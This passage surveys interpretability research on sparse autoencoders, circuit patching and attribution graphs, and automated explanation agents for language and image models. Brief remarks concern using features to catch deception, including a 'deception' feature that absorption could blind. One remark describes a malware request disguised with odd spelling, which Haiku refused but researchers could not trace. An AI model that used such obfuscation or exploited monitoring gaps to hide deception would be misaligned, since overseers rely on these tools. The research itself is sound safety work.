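Some of the features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. When the team raised this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to many kinds of programming error. When the researchers strengthened it on bug-free code, the model predicted an error message. These experiments show that the features affect the model's behavior, which the researchers couldn't have established from labels alone.

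The dictionaries had fewer usable features than their sizes suggested, because some features stop activating during training. Researchers call a feature dead if it doesn't activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live features. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features in this model therefore appears to include the dead ones. If the model contains a billion features, as he suggested it might, counting only live features lowers the share found from 3% to about 1.2%.

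Gao and colleagues showed that much of this waste was avoidable. They trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, using activations from 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of its features were dead. They initially set each feature's encoder pattern equal to its direction, and during training they used dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones had missed. The dictionary had about 15 million live features, more than Anthropic had obtained from one twice the size.

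The test for dead features can also mislabel rare ones. A feature that activates once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not activating in a sample of 10 million, so it would usually count as dead even if it worked correctly.

### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

Both teams found scaling laws in which the loss fell approximately as a power law, so each doubling of the computing budget reduced it by about the same proportion. Templeton and colleagues used their scaling law to plan their largest run. They also found that as the budget grew, the best number of features increased somewhat faster than the best number of training steps.

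Gao and colleagues published a formula for the error of GPT-4 dictionaries. With n features in the dictionary and 32 active at a time, it comes to roughly:

error = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

The error is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary doesn't explain. The first term shrinks slowly as the dictionary grows, with about 70 times as many features needed to halve it, and the second term doesn't shrink. The table shows the formula's results for 32 and 128 active features. The last two rows are for dictionaries far larger than any the team trained.

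| Features in the dictionary | Unexplained, 32 active | Unexplained, 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

The researchers hadn't initially expected that some of the activations would always stay unexplained, but their formulas fitted substantially better when they allowed for this. They suggested that some of the activations might be unstructured noise, or have a structure that a list of directions can't describe.

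They also trained SAEs on models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. With the same number of active features, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and enlarging the dictionary reduced the error more slowly than it did for smaller models. This is some of the clearest evidence that a particular interpretability method becomes less effective as models grow, though it doesn't show that the features became harder to understand.

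### Putting the reconstruction back

How much an error of 20% or 30% matters depends on how much the missing part affects the model's answers. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from their 16-million-feature dictionary. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% as much computing.

The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage done by setting all the activations to zero. If zeroing the activations raised the model's loss by 10 units, a reconstruction that raised it by 0.18 units would score 98.2%, even if years of progress had reduced the loss by only 0.18 units. Almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure because zeroing the running sum destroys so much information.

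The 10% figure is therefore more informative, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain the whole model. Losing what the dictionary missed at that one layer hurt performance about as much as cutting training compute by 90%.

### Why rare concepts go missing

Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, or roughly 19 of 32, in their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, even though the model could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. To check for each borough's feature, they gave the model the borough's name, took the five most active features, had the model explain them, and asked a person to judge whether any explanation was specific to that borough.

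To see what decided whether a concept got its own feature, the team looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. Frequency mattered most. A concept had an even chance of having a feature if it appeared about once in every N tokens, where N was the number of live features. (The exact threshold was slightly lower.)

| Size of dictionary | Dead features | Live features | How often a concept must appear for an even chance |
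|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million | once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

Researchers should therefore expect a dictionary to need about a billion live features before it includes a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, or once in several thousand books. Such a concept would still appear 15,000 times in 15 trillion tokens of training data, which could be enough for a model to learn it well.

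A dictionary with a billion live features would have about 83 times as many as the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues say the compute needed for training is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. If the data must also grow in proportion to the number of features, as they suggest it might, compute would rise by a factor of 83², or about 7,000. Gao and colleagues found that the data needed grew more slowly than the number of features, which would reduce the factor to about 1,500, but they expect that trend not to hold for very large dictionaries.

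A dictionary of a billion features would also need about 14 trillion parameters, five times as many as Kimi K3 itself, to cover only one of the model's 93 layers. Each feature needs an encoder pattern and a direction, both as long as the running sum, which has 7,168 entries in Kimi K3.

A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept can sometimes still represent it through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. Researchers may also be able to make a dictionary more likely to include a feature for a concept they care about by adding examples of it to the SAE's training data. However, Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether what mattered was the concept's frequency in that data or in the model's own training data. Adding examples also wouldn't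 help with concepts that nobody had thought of.

### The part that larger dictionaries don't reach

If dictionaries only lacked some rare features, researchers could reduce the error by making the dictionaries larger. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether missing features explained all of the error, which they called dark matter.

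One study took about 247,000 sets of activations from Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and calculated the part of each that an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) failed to reconstruct. It then used linear regression to try to predict this error from the original activations, fitting on 150,000 examples and testing on the rest. The regression explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's size. The same method could also predict about half of the error itself, ranging from 15% to 72% for different SAEs.

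The team called the other half nonlinear error. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, as long as the number of active features didn't change. Larger dictionaries reduced only the predictable part. Large and small dictionaries also did badly on the same passages of text.

Nonlinear error seems different in kind from missing features. When the team trained new SAEs on it, they got worse reconstructions and features that were harder to interpret. The error still damaged the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest. If the pattern continues for larger dictionaries, which the team assumed but couldn't test, researchers will need a different method for this error, however much computing they have.

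Curved features, such as the helix for numbers, may be one cause of the remaining error, since an SAE can approximate a curve only with straight pieces. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on 150 artificial shapes whose dimension and curvature they could vary separately. A shape's dimension determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, while its curvature determined how much error was left at the largest size. They found a similar pattern in six layers of a Gemma model. This supports the suggestion by Gao and colleagues that some of the remaining error has structure. If so, researchers could try to describe the curves directly, which would be impossible if the error were only noise.

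### Features that split and features with holes

Larger dictionaries also split features from smaller ones into narrower features. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. This makes it difficult to measure coverage by counting features. Some of the extra features, such as a group about earthquakes, represent concepts that smaller dictionaries missed, but others subdivide concepts already found.

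Splitting can be harmless, since a researcher can learn at least as much from separate features for words beginning with "L" and "l" as from a single feature covering both. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a worse problem, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover.

In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, researchers found a feature that responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature's direction included some of the "begins with S" direction, so the SAE could reconstruct the word without using the general feature. When the researchers removed that component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They call this absorption, because the more specific feature had taken over part of what the general feature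 would otherwise represent.

The sparsity penalty in the SAE's loss favors absorption. Suppose "begins with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one. Using a separate feature for each adds 2λ to the loss. Their sum has length √2, so using a single feature for it adds only about 1.41λ, and the reconstruction is just as good. Absorption similarly helps an SAE that keeps only the k strongest features, because it frees a place for another feature.

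Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another that was present in 25%. The SAE's latent for the more common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases it should have detected.

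The team found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't fix it. This may be the method's most worrying failure for safety work. A feature labelled "deception" could activate correctly on thousands of examples but fail to activate on one kind of deception that a more specific feature had absorbed. A researcher who looked only at what activates the feature wouldn't notice the missing cases.

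### Different dictionaries from the same model

An SAE begins training with random weights generated from a number called a seed. If the model has one true set of features, the seed shouldn't matter much. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed.

An algorithm paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize their average similarity. A pair counted as shared if the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both their encoder patterns and their directions. This test is fairly lenient because it allows angles of up to about 45 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart.

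Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn partly different features each time they are trained on the same model. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, separate runs with dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared only 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the share fell to 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings, so a researcher who trains only one SAE will miss features that another run would have produced.

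The dictionaries were more alike after longer training and less alike when they were larger. SAEs trained with the older penalty were also more alike than those that kept the k strongest features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses. For the same reason, many researchers call the entries in a dictionary "latents" and reserve "feature" for what the model itself represents.

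Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their experiments, the features that reappeared under different seeds accounted for most of a dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare, superficial details of the text. Groups of unstable features also covered the same region of activation space each time, even though the individual directions changed. Different sets of directions can therefore be equally valid descriptions of the same region.

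If this is right, researchers can trust the main features more than the 30% figure suggests, and could treat an unstable group of features as a single unit. But a list of separate features still won't be unique, which weakens any argument that depends on having checked every item. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an SAE can work well without having reproducible features.

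### Good scores from untrained networks

Researchers often judge a dictionary by having a language model explain the dictionary's features and testing those explanations, much as Bills and colleagues did for neurons. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this on untrained networks.

Researchers took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers. In one version they kept the learned token embeddings, and in others they randomised those too. They trained sparse autoencoders on these models and scored 100 features from each. The scores were often close to those for the trained models. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random embedding every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation, and the scores fell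 almost to chance.

A random network can score well because text already has a simple structure. If the word "lizard" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, a random network will usually turn that list into another consistent pattern, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find a "lizard" feature. The explanation of that feature is correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned.

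Features from the random networks, however, tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while features from the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected of abstract features. Among small models, the random networks also scored noticeably worse, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. A high average score is therefore least informative for large models, which are the main ones researchers want to understand.

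This doesn't undermine the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because Templeton and colleagues showed that changing it changed the model's behaviour. But they studied only a small number of features that closely. For the millions of others, researchers mostly have automatic explanations and scores. Heap and colleagues recommend reporting such scores for a random network as well.

### Repairs and the method since 2025

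The most successful repair so far is for absorption. A Matryoshka SAE must produce a good reconstruction from a small first part of its dictionary, then from larger parts, up to the whole. Because the first part has to work without a later feature for "short", training favors keeping "begins with S" intact. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this design reduced a measure of absorption on the first-letter task from 0.49 to 0.05 in Gemma 2 2B, while the share of variation explained fell by only two percentage points. However, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other types in tests on board games, where researchers know which features the model should have.

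Google DeepMind used a version of this training for its most recent public collection of SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for every layer of the five Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The collection also includes transcoders that approximate what an MLP computes, tools that follow features across layers, and dictionaries trained on the models' conversations with users.

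The collection covers far more of each network than the earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, which concentrated on one layer. But most of its dictionaries have about 16,000 or 262,000 features, and the largest, available at only four depths in each model, have about a million. If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for Gemma, even the largest would usually lack a feature for anything that appears less than once in a million tokens. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends 262,000 features for most purposes, and sometimes only 16,000 for studying circuits, because that work takes so much computation with larger dictionaries. These sizes are sensible for finding features related to a known behaviour but far too small for a complete list of a model's features.

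Researchers also have to read what the dictionaries produce. If 50 features are active on each token, a 1,000-token reply gives them 50,000 activations to examine, many of them about grammar or the choice of a particular word. In June 2026, Anthropic reported preliminary work on turn-averaged SAEs, which average the running sum over everything one participant says in a turn and find features for the average. The same reply would then have about 50 active features.

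The team tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. In one conversation, the model had wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it used the features to identify the right turn among ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time with turn-averaged features, compared with 95% with ordinary ones, because averaging removes details such as specific phrases.

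Most of the older problems remain. The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still discusses dead features, duplicated features, splitting and absorption, and features that change with the random seed. Researchers are also still working out how much data an SAE needs. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) distinguishes the number of different activations from the number of times an SAE is trained on them, which matters because reusing old activations takes less compute than running a huge model to collect more.

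## Whether circuits found in small models can be traced in large ones

Researchers look for circuits because even a complete feature dictionary wouldn't explain how a network gets from a question to an answer. Their standard tool is activation patching, in which they replace part of the network's activity with activity from a different input and check whether the answer changes.

### Patching one head at a time

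*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, the smallest model in its family, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the correct name, here "Mary", a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. The average gap between the two scores is 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other.

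GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. To find out which ones matter, a researcher can take these steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record how strongly it prefers "Mary" to "John".
2. Run it on a sentence with the same structure but unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", and record every head's output.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one head's output with its output from the second sentence.
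4. Measure the preference for "Mary" again. If it falls from 3.5 to 1, the head was probably carrying information that the model needed.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other heads, and average the results over many sentences.

Replacing a head's output can show that the head matters but not how, because the change affects what every later part of the network receives. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which sends the replacement only to chosen later heads or directly to the final scores. This let them work backwards from the answer.

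Three heads near the end of the network did most to raise the score of "Mary". On average, they gave 59% of their attention to the correct name, and they copied whichever name they attended to. Four earlier heads changed the queries of these three so that they attended less to "John". Those four depended on heads that detected that "John" was repeated. Some of these were the same kind of head that continues "Harry Potter" in repeated text, but here they marked the position of the repeated name.

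The full circuit has 26 heads. In effect, it finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. When the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average value, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the correct name.

Other tests went less well. When the researchers disabled all three copying heads, the preference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. A researcher who patches one head at a time could therefore conclude that an important head does nothing.

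Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, to see whether performance would fall equally in both. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they could try only a few. The circuit matched the model well on randomly chosen subsets, but when they searched for the worst ones, the gap between the two reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original preference. The team also left the MLPs out of their explanation, although GPT-2 small can't do the task with every MLP after the first disabled.

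The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. In sentences with an extra "Mary", the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra "John" caused no such problem. The team admitted that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

### The cost of testing every connection

The compute needed for patching grows quickly with model size. The table compares the number of runs for a single pair of sentences in GPT-2 small and in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads each.

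| What researchers test | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Each head | 144 | 5,120 |
| Each connection from a head to one in a later layer | 9,504 | about 12.9 million |
| Each pair of heads, disabled together | 10,296 | about 13.1 million |
| Each head or connection, estimated with gradients | 3 | 3 |

Automated discovery, such as the 2023 method by Conmy and colleagues, avoids trying every possible circuit but still takes about one run per connection. If, for illustration, a run of Chinchilla took one second, testing 12.9 million connections on 128 questions would take one copy of the model about 52 years.

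Gradients offer a much cheaper estimate. A gradient measures how much the final score would change if an activation changed by a tiny amount, so researchers can estimate the effect of a patch without running it:

estimated effect = (replacement activation − original activation) × gradient

One run on each of the two sentences gives all the activations, and one backward pass, the calculation that developers use in training, gives all the gradients. Three passes are therefore enough for a model of any size, though each pass takes more computation in a larger one.

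The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the score follows an S-shaped curve (the logistic function), and patching lowers an activation from 4 to 0. The score falls by 0.48, but the curve is almost flat at 4, so the estimated fall is only 0.07. Researchers can reduce the risk by using gradients to choose, say, the 100 most promising connections and then patching each one to measure its actual effect. They may still miss important connections, and even a good shortlist may not be the smallest circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues proved is hard to find.

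### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, using exam-style multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. The 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version did so only 26% of the time, about as often as guessing, so studying it could not have revealed the circuit the larger model uses for this task.

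The team could measure each component's direct effect on the answer with one ordinary run per question, because the final running sum is a total of separate contributions. Of Chinchilla's 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct contributions in favour of the correct letter. Patching those 45 together reproduced most of the model's accuracy.

The most interesting heads were the "correct letter" heads. If the right answer is C, other heads first carry information from the text of that answer to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads then use this information to attend to the letter "C" and raise its score.

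To find out what information the heads were using, Lieberum and colleagues compressed their queries and keys from 128 dimensions to three. The heads worked as well as before. In one head, the keys for the four letters formed separate clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. The team guessed that the three dimensions represented an item's place in a list, so that "C" meant "third item".

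That explanation seems incomplete, because the labels themselves also mattered. Changing the punctuation or removing the introduction made no significant difference, but when the team replaced A to D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently combined a general idea of list position with something specific to the usual letters.

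The methods for locating important components worked on Chinchilla, a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small, but Lieberum and colleagues could only partly explain what those components did. Size may not be the reason, because Wang and colleagues also couldn't fully explain how their circuit in GPT-2 small behaved on sentences with an extra "Mary". Lieberum and colleagues did not study how Chinchilla determines which answer is correct, which is probably much harder to trace than how it selects a letter.

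### Tracing features through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Attention heads and whole MLPs do many unrelated jobs, so in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built circuits from features instead. They worked on an 18-layer test model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

Their method begins with a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, while a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. It does this with a few features from a large dictionary, so it can describe a step in the computation. In the cross-layer version that the team used, each feature can contribute to the output of the MLP in its own layer and in every later layer:

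strengths of the features in layer k: aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

predicted output of the MLP in layer m: ŷₘ = D₁,ₘa₁ + D₂,ₘa₂ + … + Dₘ,ₘaₘ

Here xₖ is the running sum at layer k, Eₖ contains the patterns that the features respond to, and Dₖ,ₘ contains what layer k's features add in layer m. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero.

Replacing every MLP with these predictions produces a replacement model, a more readable approximation of the original. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test cases were harder than average because the team left out tokens that the original predicted very confidently, but the result also reflects errors that build up from layer to layer.

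Haiku was harder to approximate than the 18-layer model. Its largest dictionary had 30 million features, three times as many as the 18-layer model's, and used about 235 per token rather than 88. Its average reconstruction error was still nearly twice as high, at 21.7% compared with 11.5%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the difference fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that larger models need larger dictionaries.

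To study a prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model's mistakes with error terms. If an MLP's output was 10 and the transcoder predicted 8, an error term adds the missing 2. They also hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same answer as the original on that prompt, though it may reach that answer differently.

The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how tokens, active features and error terms affect one another and the final scores. The strength of each connection is the source's activation multiplied by a weight. A feature's incoming connections add up to its total input, so a total of 5 might consist of 4 from one feature, 1.5 from another and −0.5 from an error term.

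For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Haiku had two main routes. Features on one combined the final digits, 6 and 9, and favoured answers ending in 5. Features on the other used the approximate size of the numbers and favoured answers near 92, so the two routes together favoured 95.

A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the team tested it by changing features in that model. When they reversed the features for the final digit 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. The approximate-size route hardly changed. Reversing the features for the final digit 9 produced 91, although the same logic would suggest 92.

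Across many features, the graphs predicted the effects of such changes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's predicted and measured influence on another. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers later. The individual case studies were also easy tests to pass, because the team usually changed several features at once and chose the layers where the change had the largest effect.

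Labels can't replace experiments that suppress features, because features with the same label can affect a model's answer differently. In preliminary work from May 2026, Anthropic described two features that both seemed to represent "green" and were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature's connections to later parts of the model mostly concerned the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. Claude Opus 4.7 was barely better than chance at picking out the influential feature from a group of similar ones when it saw only the text that activated them. It did modestly better when it also saw their connections to later parts of the model.

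### The prompts that tracing can't explain

According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the research, the method gives satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts. The successful examples also take a lot of work. Even for a short prompt, a graph can have millions of connections. The team's software typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Researchers then group related features by hand, because the team found no automatic method good enough. If, for illustration, this took two hours per prompt and a quarter of attempts succeeded, each satisfying account would take eight hours on average.

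The largest omission is attention. Because the researchers fix the attention patterns, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that Haiku predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that attention heads matched the second "Aunt" with the first, a mechanism researchers already understood from much smaller models.

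The same thing happened when Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the label "(B)", but did not show how the model connected that label to the correct year. Lieberum and colleagues had explained part of that step in Chinchilla two years earlier by studying attention heads. Circuit tracing describes what MLPs do in more detail, but for this kind of question it explains less than the older method.

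Error terms can also hide a circuit. When someone disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal began. This failure matters because people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write unusual prompts.

Finally, the graphs show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the question is about someone famous. The team found them by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A researcher who didn't already suspect such a mechanism would have had tens of millions of inactive features to search through.

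### Replications in smaller models

Other groups have since rebuilt the method. In a joint review on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, though some parts were unreadable or missing. For example, when Google's Gemma 2 2B completed "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", it activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". It also used shortcuts that led directly from Dallas to Austin.

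The review's contributors come from Anthropic as well as EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, so it isn't fully independent. However, anyone can check the method with *circuit-tracer*, a free package on PyPI that lets users draw the graphs and test them by changing features. By the time of the review, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire used its own version of circuit tracing to study how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Other researchers had already partly explained this by finding neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of those before it, whatever the starting year is.

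Goodfire found useful features, but they formed a collection of rough rules, while the neurons had looked more like a single comparison. The feature that most raised the score of "18" favoured large numbers in general, so it could support 62 even after a starting year of 90. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14. Both descriptions might be partly right, or the transcoder might have split one mechanism into many features.

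These replications make it unlikely that the original results were peculiar to Anthropic's models or software. They provide little evidence about whether circuit tracing works as models grow, because they used small models, with no more than about 4 billion parameters. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the circuits researchers found in these models were often less interesting than those in Haiku, and work to extend the tools to larger models was still under way.

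### Attention design and compact circuits

Most researchers expect circuits to spread over more components as models grow. Venkatesh argued in *Architecture, Not Scale* (May 2026) that the design of the attention heads matters more than model size. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values, while in grouped-query attention, which developers adopted to save memory, several query heads share one set of keys and values.

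Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use the standard design, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped one. He tested them on three tasks: the Mary-and-John task, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recalling simple facts. For each task, he removed the most important heads until performance fell by 80%. The table shows how many he had to remove. The fact-recall results use facts that every model in the same family knew.

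| Model | Attention | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Pythia-160M couldn't do the repeated-sequence task. The important attention heads in Pythia changed between easier and harder facts, while those in Qwen2.5 stayed the same. Venkatesh concludes that many large models may be easier to study than people assume, since most of the leading ones use grouped-query attention or something similar.

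However, part of the difference may come from how Venkatesh counted. Removing one shared set of keys and values takes it away from every query head in the group. Each group in Qwen2.5-7B has seven query heads, so six removals could disrupt up to 42 of them, more than the 28 heads in Pythia-6.9B.

Finding a head whose removal ruins a task also doesn't necessarily explain how the model does the task. In the two larger Qwen models, the crucial head for both names and facts was in the first layer, so it may do something basic that many tasks need rather than anything specific to names or facts.

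There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in their training data and methods as well as their attention, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only a comparison of matched models could isolate the cause. The models also weren't very good at the name task, giving the correct name between 1.3 and 3.9 times the probability of the wrong one, compared with 35 times for GPT-2 small in the earlier study. The preprint is also inconsistent in places. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, its text gives eight removals and its table gives one.

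The experiment is still useful evidence that the number of important heads doesn't have to rise with the number of parameters. But its largest model has about 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as Chinchilla, and all three tasks are simple. Venkatesh didn't test whether circuits for behaviors such as deception would be equally compact.

### From single prompts to a whole model

Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one occasion. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To learn that, researchers have to work out what many graphs have in common.

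Attribution graphs may not reveal a method that many computations share. Graphs for addition contain features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, but they don't show the helix that language models seem to use to represent numbers. Someone could collect thousands of these graphs, each correct about its own sum, and still miss the helix.

Researchers could instead study the weights between transcoder features, which stay the same for every prompt. But 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and many pairs are strongly connected even though their features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filter out these false connections by checking which features are active together, but this also tends to remove real connections through which one feature keeps another inactive.

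A component can also have different functions in different circuits. The heads that continue repeated text in one task mark a repeated name in another. Wang and colleagues recognised these heads from earlier work, which gives some support to Cammarata's argument that understanding builds on itself. But because a component's function can vary, researchers can't describe it fully from one circuit, or explain a model by describing each circuit separately.

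Ameisen and colleagues studied addition by running a model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and keeping only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Within this small domain, most of the fixed connections between features made sense, and they formed a general version of the circuit for 36 + 59. The researchers had mislabelled several features when they relied on ordinary text, and they found these mistakes only because they could check every sum. Researchers who study refusal cannot check their labels this way, because nobody can list every request that a model might refuse.

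## Whether AI systems can do the work of explaining other AI systems

If a researcher needed five minutes to study each of Kimi K3's 253 million expert units, the job would take about 10,500 years of full-time work.

A language model could do the same work much more cheaply. The simplest method is to show it the text that activates a unit and ask for a description, as Bills and colleagues did with GPT-4. A more thorough method uses an agent, a model that can choose and run its own experiments. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built one for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). For each part of a network, it ran an average of 4.5 rounds of experiments and used its tools 14.2 times. The table uses illustrative assumptions: a researcher costs $200,000 a year, each round takes 10,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $2.

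| Who explains the units | Work per unit | Work for 253 million units | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 5 minutes | 10,500 years | $2.1 billion |
| A model, in one pass | 10,000 tokens | 2.5 trillion tokens | $5 million |
| An agent, in 4.5 rounds | 45,000 tokens | 11 trillion tokens | $23 million |

These figures exclude the cost of running Kimi K3 for the experiments, but the agent would still be much cheaper than people if it cost ten times as much.

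Checking the results is harder. At five minutes each, people would need 105 years to check 1% of the explanations. They could check a random sample of 1,000 in about two working weeks, but that would show only roughly how many explanations were wrong, not which ones.

### Agents that run experiments

MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an agent that explains neurons in image models. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes the instructions for a recent version. The agent can retrieve the real images that most strongly activate a neuron, generate new images from a written description, edit existing ones, and measure how the neuron responds. It writes a short program for each experiment, looks at the results and revises its hypothesis. After at most 25 rounds, it must give a description and a short label for the neuron.

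Suppose the images that most strongly activate a neuron all show dogs on grass. A model that saw only those images might answer "dogs". An agent could also generate images of a dog on sand and an empty lawn, and test the neuron on both. If only the lawn activated the neuron, the agent could rule out "dogs".

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor called SAIA, which can reuse data from its earlier experiments, choose how to display text and images, and work with newer underlying models.

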